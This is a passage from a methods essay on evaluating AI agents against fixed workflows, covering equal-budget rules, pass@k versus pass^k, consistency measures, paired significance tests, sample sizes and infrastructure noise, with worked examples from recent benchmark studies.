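Some papers state their rules for equal treatment. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises the harness and also trains small additions to the model, and compares it with five methods that search for better harnesses. All of them used GPT-5.5 as the optimizer and the same small Qwen models to do the tasks, and none used the test tasks during the search. The budget counted complete attempts at tasks but not GPT-5.5's own work, a rule that favours methods that do a lot of analysis between attempts.

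The rules did not equalize search budgets. Two rivals aimed for 30 valid candidates each and another trained for up to nine rounds, while HarnessForge generated eight candidates in each of three rounds. A more serious problem is that the same optimizer and the same ban on test tasks did not produce five strong competitors. On a set of search questions, HarnessForge's starting harness scored 34.3 with the smaller Qwen model before any tuning, while all five rivals scored between 28.3 and 30.3 after tuning. On ToolHop, a benchmark of tool use, three of the five scored below the starting harness's 41.0. The rivals may have started from weaker programs, or tuning may have made them worse. Adding a plain, untuned system to every results table would make this problem easy to spot.

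Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, set stricter rules for comparing methods that let an agent learn from past tasks. Their own method tests each lesson before it goes into the agent's memory. In controlled comparisons, every method gets:

- the same base model and, where possible, the same agent loop;
- the same tools;
- the same amount of memory;
- the same number of training tasks and attempts to update the memory;
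- no access to test tasks before the final evaluation;
- the same access to automatic checkers during development.

Methods that need a much larger search budget, extra data or further training go into a separate table for "native settings". This is sensible because a small budget could severely limit a method that depends on a long search, while its full budget would give it an unfair advantage. With two tables, readers can see how each method performs under shared conditions and how the resource-intensive ones perform as their designers intended.

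The published results follow these rules only in part. None of the paper's seven numbered tables is a native-settings table, and the main comparison mixes systems built on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, although readers can still compare rows with the same model. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the new method with DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 39.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 26.4 per cent for the best rival with that model. The methods had equal access to the checkers but used them unequally. By default, the new method tries each proposed lesson on 40 test cases before storing it, whereas a method that writes a note after a failure needs none. With a log of the checks each method used, readers could judge how much of the lead might come from the extra testing.

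### Thirty-five releases without a clear gain

Months of engineering don't necessarily raise a harness's score. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. The researchers ran one fixed Qwen model on their own server so no unannounced model update could affect the results. Each release made two attempts at fixing each of the same 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

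The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5 per cent across releases, ranging from 23 per cent to 39 per cent, the latter reached by one of the earliest releases. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.21, which isn't statistically significant, though a modest upward trend remains possible. The average number of tokens per bug rose by over 70 per cent, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Longer instructions and tool descriptions contributed to the increase, as did more turns.

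Much of the variation between releases may be chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that their two runs agreed too closely for chance to explain it, but the runs gave different outcomes for about 12 per cent of the bugs. Noise of that size would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points, compared with the observed spread of 16. The ten-minute limit per bug may also have held back later releases, which took more turns.

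The developers weren't tuning Qwen Code for this benchmark, either. One of the releases added interface translations and a new output format, which users may want but which fix no bugs. The study therefore provides little evidence of what 35 rounds of targeted tuning would achieve. It does show that a product's age, or the hours spent on it, is a poor measure of how well it is tuned for a particular task. An experimenter who uses such a product as an arm should record its version number and use separate development tasks to choose the version, because picking the release that scored 39 per cent for that score would be another way of selecting for luck.

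## Should an arm be scored on succeeding once or succeeding every time?

The same configuration can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. An arm that solves every task half the time has the same average as one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Which is better depends on how people will use the system, so an experimenter has to decide whether to count succeeding once or succeeding every time.

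### Three scores from the same runs

Let p be the probability that an arm solves a given task in one run. Each of the following scores is a mean over all the tasks:

- **Average success** is the mean of p, the chance that a single run succeeds.
- **pass@k** ("pass at k") is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** ("pass hat k") is the mean of p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

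When k is 1, all three are equal. Experimenters don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the c successes and estimate the scores from

average success: c / n,

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and n is at least k. The last two formulas consider every group of k runs among the n. Suppose three of five runs succeed and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 instead, and this shortcut is too high on average. The formula has no such bias, because each group of k runs has a probability of exactly p^k of succeeding throughout.

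The pass@k formula comes from a 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Tests can check a program automatically, so it made sense to generate many programs and see whether any worked. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, averaged about 61 per cent on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25 per cent. With a 61 per cent chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

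The n runs have to be separate attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that set n to the number of unit tests for a single attempt and c to the number it passed. Suppose one attempt passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5. Neither has solved its task, but with k = 5 the formula gives 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. In simulated data for three agents, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, whereas the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.13.

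The researchers say this error is current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own benchmark code, so how common it is remains unclear. The name of their corrected score, "reliability@k", is also misleading, because the score is still the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An arm that often fails can therefore score highly.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose arm A solves every task with probability 0.6, while arm B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

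| | Average success | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Arm B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For arm A, pass@4 is 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97 and pass^4 is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. Arm B's score does not change with repetition. Arm A therefore scores well above arm B if one success in four is enough, and well below it if all four runs have to succeed. The two metrics already rank the arms in opposite orders at k = 2.

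The case of k = 2 shows why. If m is the average success and v is the variance of p across tasks, then

pass^2 = m² + v,

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v.

The variance is 0 for arm A and 0.25 for arm B. If two arms have the same average, the arm whose tasks come closer to always succeeding or always failing has a higher pass^2 and a pass@2 that is lower by the same amount.

An experimenter who doesn't want to commit to one value of k can plot the whole distribution of success probabilities across tasks. An earlier paper also called *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a system solves with probability at least τ. Arm A's Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.6 and 0 above that. Arm B's is 0.5 at every threshold above zero, so A is ahead below 0.6 and B is ahead above it.

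The scores in the table are all summaries of this curve. The plain area under it is the average success. With G(τ) for Cover@τ, Dragoi and colleagues prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ,

and the same argument gives

pass^k = ∫₀¹ k τ^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

The first integral gives most weight to low thresholds, where occasional success is enough, and the second gives most weight to high ones. If one arm's curve is never below the other's, that arm does at least as well on all three scores. If the curves cross, the winner may depend on which score is used.

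Dragoi and colleagues found a case where the ranking of two models depended on how reliably they had to solve each problem. They compared versions of one small model trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. On a set of integration problems, two of the versions had nearly the same average success, 59.7 and 58.6 per cent. The first solved 66.0 per cent of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 62.0 per cent for the second. But the second solved 56.3 per cent in at least four-fifths of its attempts, compared with 48.7 per cent for the first.

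They also show that pass@k can reward guessing when k is large. On a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values, the original model reached a pass@k of 1 with about 8,000 tries per question.

Estimating the curve takes many runs per task. An arm with a true success probability of 0.9 on a task will succeed in all five of five runs 59 per cent of the time, so it will often look perfectly reliable. If researchers publish the number of runs (n) and successes (c) for every task, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

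### Matching the score to the use

pass@k is the right score when people can try several times, failures do no harm and a trustworthy check picks out the good attempt. Scientific discovery can meet these conditions. In *Automating ML for Science*, where agents try to improve published machine-learning models, the researchers care most about whether the best run produces a new insight. On one of the problems, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. The estimate of pass@2 for that insight is therefore 0.83, while pass^2 is only 0.17. A laboratory can test the new objective on held-out data, so it has little reason to mind that half of the runs missed it.

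A user who has no good way to check the k attempts and picks one at random does no better than with a single run. Retrying also doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent a customer the wrong refund.

pass^k suits work that repeats without supervision. An arm with a 0.9 chance of completing a daily job has only a 0.48 chance of getting through a week without a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. If a person reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. In an unattended system, the same mistake takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may therefore be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. For an approval-gated arm, this means that the experimenter should score what gets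 through the gate, not what the model first proposes.

An unattended system doesn't always need a high pass^k, though. If a shop serves 100 customers who each make a different request once, it can expect arm A to satisfy 60 and arm B 50. Arm B becomes the better choice if the shop can predict which requests arm B will fail and send those to its staff. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that, when two models are equally accurate, developers can debug or isolate a fixed set of failures much more easily than failures that change from run to run.

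Some recent benchmarks publish more than one score. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks that involved operating software services or advising a simulated client. A run passed if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. The results for three of the models, in percentages, show how much the choice of score matters.

| Model | Average score | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
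|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 82.9 | 57.8 |

The three models score almost the same on Pass@3, but Gemini is 10 points behind Sonnet on Pass^3. Ye and colleagues then made some of the service calls fail or stall at random. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 60 per cent, Pass@3 hardly changed, while Pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The models could usually work around the failures in at least one of three attempts, but not in all three.

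All the models ran in the same harness, so these results don't compare configurations. The same test would work well for comparing a workflow with an agent, because a workflow's code can retry a failed call automatically, whereas an agent has to decide to retry.

### Are fixed workflows more consistent than agents?

Developers often choose workflows because they expect less variation, as in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*. Testing that expectation requires a measure of consistency that doesn't simply reward a higher success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success. This ratio is 0.36 for arm A and 1 for arm B. Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, the mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, which is 1 if every task always has the same outcome and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.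 Arm A scores 0.04 and arm B scores 1.

Having few runs inflates outcome consistency, because the observed success rates scatter around the true ones. With five runs per task, arm A would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04. Two arms therefore need the same number of runs to be compared on this measure.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all of them and had improved little over two years of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The study used one harness per benchmark, so it can't show whether a workflow would have been more consistent.

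The closest evidence on that question comes from *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which built workflows automatically from records of past tasks. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini in their workflow and in a free ReAct loop, ten times on each of 200 queries (50 each from finance, sports, travel and weather). A language model graded the answers. The coefficient of variation of each query's ten scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, was 62 per cent lower on average in the workflow.

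Part of this difference comes from the measure, because a higher mean lowers the coefficient even if the scores are just as spread out. But the workflow's mean score was only 18 per cent higher, which would lower the coefficient by about 15 per cent. Tuning is a bigger concern, because Hao and colleagues tested up to 30 versions of the workflow against reference answers but did not tune the ReAct loop.

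The third system, AFlow, also produces workflows and had about the same mean score as ReAct. The published figures imply that its coefficient of variation was about 47 per cent lower than ReAct's. But AFlow was tuned too, and its workflow called no real tools, which removes one source of variation.

A second experiment found no consistent benefit. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) compared a free agent with a harness that fixed the order of four steps and allowed one tool at each. Two small open models calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract, 100 times in each arm. Dhage measured the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

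| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Fixing the steps improved the match significantly in one case and worsened it significantly in two. Dhage traced the differences to the plan the model wrote before starting, in which it might call the same step "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. Tools, steps and final answers were nearly identical in both arms. When the harness required a plan in a set format, the share of matching runs rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. That gain was partly automatic, because the harness then recorded a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own words. Success rates were 97 to 100 per cent throughout, so the tasks were too easy to show whether the fixed order would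 have prevented failures.

One reason for such mixed results may be that agents already call tools in a fairly regular order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured the similarity of ten runs of each of 19 tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of tools scored 0.87, and the inputs to the tools, such as search queries and dates, scored 0.69. A workflow that fixes the order but lets the model write the inputs therefore doesn't constrain the more variable part. The order may still matter more for success, since Dhage notes that consistency in the order predicted success in that study, while consistency in the inputs did not.

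Code can also replace most of the model's decisions. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) turned records of an agent's successful runs into workflows for three chores on a phone and a music service. The workflows solved all 30 new cases, and the agent solved 29. The workflows still solved all 30 when the agent's own model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made their few remaining decisions.

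Each system attempted each case only once, so the experiment didn't measure consistency. But the workflow for deleting old songs made no model calls, so it should do the same thing every time it runs on the same data, even if that thing is wrong. When García-Carrasco and colleagues built workflows from a single record, the song workflow solved only 2 of 10 new cases because its procedure included details specific to that record. When they used three records, it solved all 10.

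The most direct test would compare pass^k for a workflow and an agent running the same model, but these studies don't report it. Their results fit the claim that variation falls when code takes over decisions the model would make differently from run to run, which is narrower than the usual claim. A workflow that leaves such decisions to the model can still vary widely, as the CodeContests+ pipeline did when its scores differed by more than 50 points across four repeats. An agent's average score can also hide occasional very bad runs, as GPT-5's did on ComtradeBench.

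### Does pass^k punish harmless variation?

An agent can take a different route each time and still score well on pass^k, which counts only outcomes. In τ-bench, the conversation can go in many directions as long as the database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the required information. This is the main reply to critics who might object that demanding the same result every time penalises useful flexibility. An agent that varies its route may be doing nothing wrong, and may cope better when its usual route is blocked.

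*Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026) gives an example of how much the route can vary. An agent repeatedly set up an analysis that finds genetic variants, taking between 3 and 11 steps. It reproduced the reference result exactly in 95 per cent of the runs that the researchers could evaluate. pass^k would count each exact reproduction as a success, whatever the number of steps. The researchers left out two runs that produced no usable result, which pass^k would count as failures.

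Some products are meant to produce varied outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a brainstorming tool should not return the same ideas every time, and suggest that developers leave out any consistency measure that conflicts with their system's purpose. But pass^k can still be appropriate for such a tool if the grader accepts any good set of ideas.

The objection has more force when the grader is too strict. *T1-Bench* (2026), which reports both pass@k and pass^k, passes a conversation only if it includes every tool call and input in a reference solution and the tool outputs match exactly, so an agent that solves the problem with a different call fails. Even a grader that checks outcomes can reject good work. García-Carrasco's agent failed once, on a task where it moved the right alarm to the right time and switched off the others, but also returned "22:30" when the grader expected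 no answer.

When a grader wrongly rejects good runs, pass^k falls more than the average score does. If it rejects 5 per cent of good runs at random, an arm that never makes an error will average 0.95 but have a pass^8 of only 0.66. The loss is likely to be larger for an agent than for a workflow, because a workflow's output varies less and its programmer can match that output to the grader's format once. Before reporting a difference in pass^k, an experimenter should therefore read the failed runs on tasks that an arm usually solves.

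## How many tasks and runs does it take to tell two arms apart?

On any score, a gap between two arms may be due to chance. Suppose a team has tuned an agent and a workflow and runs each once on 200 test bugs. The agent fixes 136 of them (68 per cent) and the workflow fixes 124 (62 per cent). How strongly the six-point gap suggests a real difference depends on how many bugs had different results in the two arms, which readers cannot work out from the percentages alone.

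### Comparing the arms task by task

In a *paired design*, both arms attempt the same tasks and the experimenter keeps the result for each one. The invented results for the 200 bugs are:

| | Workflow fixed it | Workflow failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fixed it** | 110 | 26 |
| **Agent failed** | 14 | 50 |

On 160 bugs the arms had the same result, so those bugs say nothing about which arm is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 40. If the arms were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b bugs that only the agent fixed and c that only the workflow fixed,

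z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (26 − 14) / √40 ≈ 1.90,

which is just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. When there are few disagreements, exact coin-toss probabilities are safer than this approximation.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the arms as if they had attempted different bugs, the interval would run from −3.3 to 15.3. As with the choice between tuned versions, using the same tasks reduces the noise, and here it helps as much as more than doubling the number of bugs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

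But both arms must start from exactly the same state. Jarmak rejected one planned pairing because one arm received an altered copy of the repository under the same task name.

### A sample-size calculation

The team could have worked out beforehand what size of gap it was likely to detect. Let d be the share of tasks on which the arms disagree and δ the true gap. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent *power* (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists), the number of tasks needed is about

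n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ².

If the arms disagree on 20 per cent of tasks and the gap is 5 points, the top of the fraction is about 1.56 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 625. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 155 tasks, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,740. The number of tasks needed also rises with disagreement. For a 5-point gap, it is about 310 at 10 per cent disagreement and about 940 at 30 per cent.

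In many experiments, a reasonable guess is that the two arms will disagree on 20 per cent of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference in their scores on a task is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For pass-or-fail tasks that variance equals d − δ², so two systems that each solve about 70 per cent of tasks should disagree on roughly 20 per cent. Arms that share a model may disagree less. In Liu and Han's study, changing the harness typically changed the outcome for 13 per cent of hard bugs. A pilot run gives a better estimate than either figure.

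Agent benchmarks are often too small to detect gaps of this size. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which have between 33 and 307 tasks. The table applies the formula to some of them and to the full SWE-bench Verified, assuming 20 per cent disagreement and one run per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap detectable with 80 per cent power |
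|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.6 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 7.1 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 9.7 points |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 12.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, or τ-bench's airline tasks | 50 | about 17 points |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | none |

On AssistantBench, the test would lack 80 per cent power even if every disagreement favoured the same arm.

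A benchmark's task count can also overstate how many of its tasks help tell two arms apart. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If every arm fails the broken tasks no matter what it does, a benchmark of 625 tasks with that defect rate has only about 440 useful ones.

An experiment with four arms has six pairs to compare, which raises the chance that at least one gap looks significant by luck. The library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pair in the experiment, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. The correction makes each test stricter, so the experiment needs more tasks.

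### More tasks or more runs?

Running each task several times also reduces noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, two identical arms, each run once on the benchmark, would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

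Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Bjarnason and colleagues set it to zero and still found about as much variation between runs. The change also cut one agent's score from 31 to 20 per cent, so testing at zero would have meant measuring a different system.

Three runs on each of 200 bugs give 600 results per arm but still only 200 independent tasks. Runs of the same task form a *cluster*, because an easy bug is easy every time. McNemar's test assumes one result per task, so it doesn't suit repeated runs. An experimenter should instead average the runs for each task and arm, take the difference between the arms, and analyse the 200 differences. Treating the 600 results as independent would overstate the certainty of the finding. Overconfidence from various causes seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)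 cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

Repeating runs can shrink an apparent lead, as Jarmak shows. One configuration of a coding system led another by 0.054 on a 0-to-1 scale across five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs per task, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task vanished. The 15 runs per arm counted as five observations, one per task, and the remaining difference was not significant.

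Miller's sample-size formula separates the two sources of noise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the arms, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances within a task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. Extra runs shrink only the last two terms. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6, so beyond ten runs the money is better spent on new tasks.

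Extra runs are most useful when the arms are similar. Wang found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds task noise in paired comparisons. For two training runs that started from the same model, task noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth as large as run-to-run noise. Two arms that use the same model may resemble that case, unless one lacks a tool that certain tasks require. The difference between the arms would then vary greatly from task to task, and more runs wouldn't reduce that variation.

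Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per arm can detect a 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs a 1-point gap. These figures look far more encouraging than the sample sizes above because the calculation treats the 500 bugs as fixed. They are right for deciding which arm is better on those bugs. A developer who wants to know which arm will do better on next year's bugs also has to allow for chance in which bugs the benchmark includes, which rerunning the same bugs can't measure.

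### Showing that a limit costs little

Failing to find a significant gap doesn't show that a bounded arm performs as well as a free one. Suppose a workflow solves 10 per cent fewer tasks than an agent. By the sample-size formula, an experiment on a 50-task benchmark with 20 per cent disagreement would miss the loss about two times in three, and the paper would report "no significant difference".

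A *non-inferiority test* is designed for this situation. The experimenter first chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The bounded arm counts as non-inferior if the whole 95 per cent interval for

S(bounded) − S(free)

lies above −Δ. An *equivalence test* also requires the interval to lie below +Δ. Non-inferiority is usually enough for measuring the cost of a limit, since nobody minds if the bounded arm turns out to be better.

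In the example with 200 bugs, the workflow scored 6 points below the agent, with an interval from −12.1 to 0.1. The difference isn't significant, but the workflow also fails a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin. The experiment hasn't settled whether the workflow is worse, because the results are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 12 points.

If two arms are truly equal and disagree on 20 per cent of tasks, it takes about 630 tasks to show with 80 per cent power that one arm's success rate is less than 5 percentage points below the other's, and about 3,900 to show that it is less than 2 points below. Evaluators have to set this margin, the largest loss they would accept, before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one just wide enough to contain the interval. The margin should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A company might, for instance,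 accept five more unfixed bugs per hundred in return for having a person check every edit.

Khatri (2026) faced these limits in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* A context file is a page of instructions about a project, often named AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads when it starts. Khatri compared three arms: no file, the file in every prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could choose to open. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex attempted 17, with three runs of each task in each arm.

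| Agent | No file | File in every prompt | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri averaged the three runs of each task before testing and found no significant difference for either agent. But in a simulation, the same design detected a true 30-point effect only 57 per cent of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80 per cent power would take 120 to 200 tasks, a range that includes the 155 calculated above.

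Khatri also reports that the arms differed by less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but calls these bounds descriptive and not a properly powered equivalence claim. That caution is justified because the bounds come from resampling the same few tasks, most of which an agent either always passed or always failed, so they may understate how much results would vary on new tasks. The different bounds for the two agents also suggest that Khatri took them from the results and did not fix a margin beforehand. The study makes a very large effect of context files unlikely, but a 10-point effect in either direction remains possible.

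In the simulation, going from three runs to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 per cent, which doesn't fit Khatri's conclusion that extra runs barely help. Even with ten runs, the comparison would still cover only 17 tasks from three Python projects.

Pilot runs could make such experiments more efficient by screening out tasks that every arm always passes or always fails. Experimenters should pilot every arm, because a task can be borderline (sometimes passed and sometimes failed) for one arm but not another. This was true of six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted. They should then discard the pilot results, because otherwise an arm that was unlucky in the pilot will seem to improve in the real experiment.

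### What more tasks cannot fix

Hardy and colleagues asked how much of the noise in agent leaderboards would disappear with more tasks. They analysed 29,923 runs covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark, they modelled the log-odds of success as

constant + task + model + harness + (task × model) + (task × harness) + (model × harness).

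Each term after the constant has its own variance. The last one, σ²_MH, is large when some harnesses suit some models better than others. From these variances they calculated *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how far two harnesses would put the same models in the same order. With n tasks it is

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n + σ²_MH + σ²_e/n),

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_TM that of the task × model term and σ²_e the leftover noise. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95 per cent interval for the lowest one runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

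Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by n but does not change σ²_MH. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Comparisons between arms are more exposed to this problem than comparisons between models. When two models run in the same harness, a feature that helps both equally cancels out. An agent and a workflow have different harnesses, so nothing cancels. The noise from tasks and runs then adds to the spread between harnesses calculated earlier. With h harnesses per arm, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

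2τ²/h + v/n,

where τ is the standard deviation among harnesses of the same kind and v/n is the noise from tasks and runs. With the earlier figure of 7 points for τ, one harness per arm, 500 tasks and 20 per cent disagreement, the gap has a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Unlimited tasks would reduce it only to 9.9, whereas a second harness in each arm would bring it down to about 7.

This matters for general claims about agents and workflows. But a developer choosing between two finished systems is also choosing their harnesses, so τ drops out of the calculation and more tasks do help. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboards ranked fixed pairs of model and harness very reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone.

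They also estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. A new harness can therefore change which tasks a system solves without raising its total. Two arms that differ in this way will often disagree on individual tasks but have only a small gap between their totals, and this combination takes the most tasks to detect.

No number of tasks can measure the value of an option the model never uses, such as skipping a failed request, which Zhang and colleagues allowed their models to do on ComtradeBench.

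### Failures that are not the model's

A run can also fail because a machine runs out of memory or the model's provider has an outage. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the memory and processing power available. The strictest setting killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

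Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but the change in success rates was within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that need more of it, such as installing a full set of data-science packages instead of writing the mathematical code itself. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points.

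The same limit can affect two arms differently. An agent that installs packages and runs tests may hit a memory limit that a single call never approaches. Longer runs are also more exposed to provider errors. If each model call has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the run, an agent that makes 60 calls loses about 6 per cent of its runs. In Starace's GAIA study, one unreadable error code ended runs only in the planning loops.

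The experimenter should decide how to count such failures before seeing any scores. The following rules suit most comparisons:

| Failure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The run reaches a time or turn limit that real users would face | As a failure of the arm |
| The context overflows | As a failure of the arm, since managing context is the harness's job |
| The provider has an outage or returns a server error | Rerun, up to a number of retries fixed in advance, then count as a failure |
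| The machine runs out of memory | As a failure if real users would have the same limit; otherwise raise the limit and rerun both arms |
| The task or its scorer is broken | Remove the task from every arm |

Rerunning every failed run is a mistake because it gives extra attempts to the arm that fails more. Dropping failed runs is also risky, because an arm that loses runs on hard tasks ends up with an easier set. Even OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The missing 23 tasks could move a score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points.

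If some runs remain lost, the experimenter can report the gap twice, counting all the lost runs first as failures and then as successes. Suppose eight of the agent's 64 failures on the 200 bugs were provider outages. The agent's lead would be 6 points if all eight runs would have failed anyway and 10 points if all would have succeeded. Anthropic's engineers have noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the provider's servers respond more slowly when busy. Alternating the arms task by task, instead of running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, exposes both to the same conditions.

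## Do agents still win when every arm has the same budget?

An agent that makes 50 model calls on a bug has far more chances to fix it than a single call. Suppose one call fixes a particular bug 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 50 independent calls produces a working patch is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, even though no call uses the results of the others. An agent that fixes the bug 80 per cent of the time would therefore do much better than a single call, but worse than 50 independent calls if somebody can tell which of the 50 patches works.

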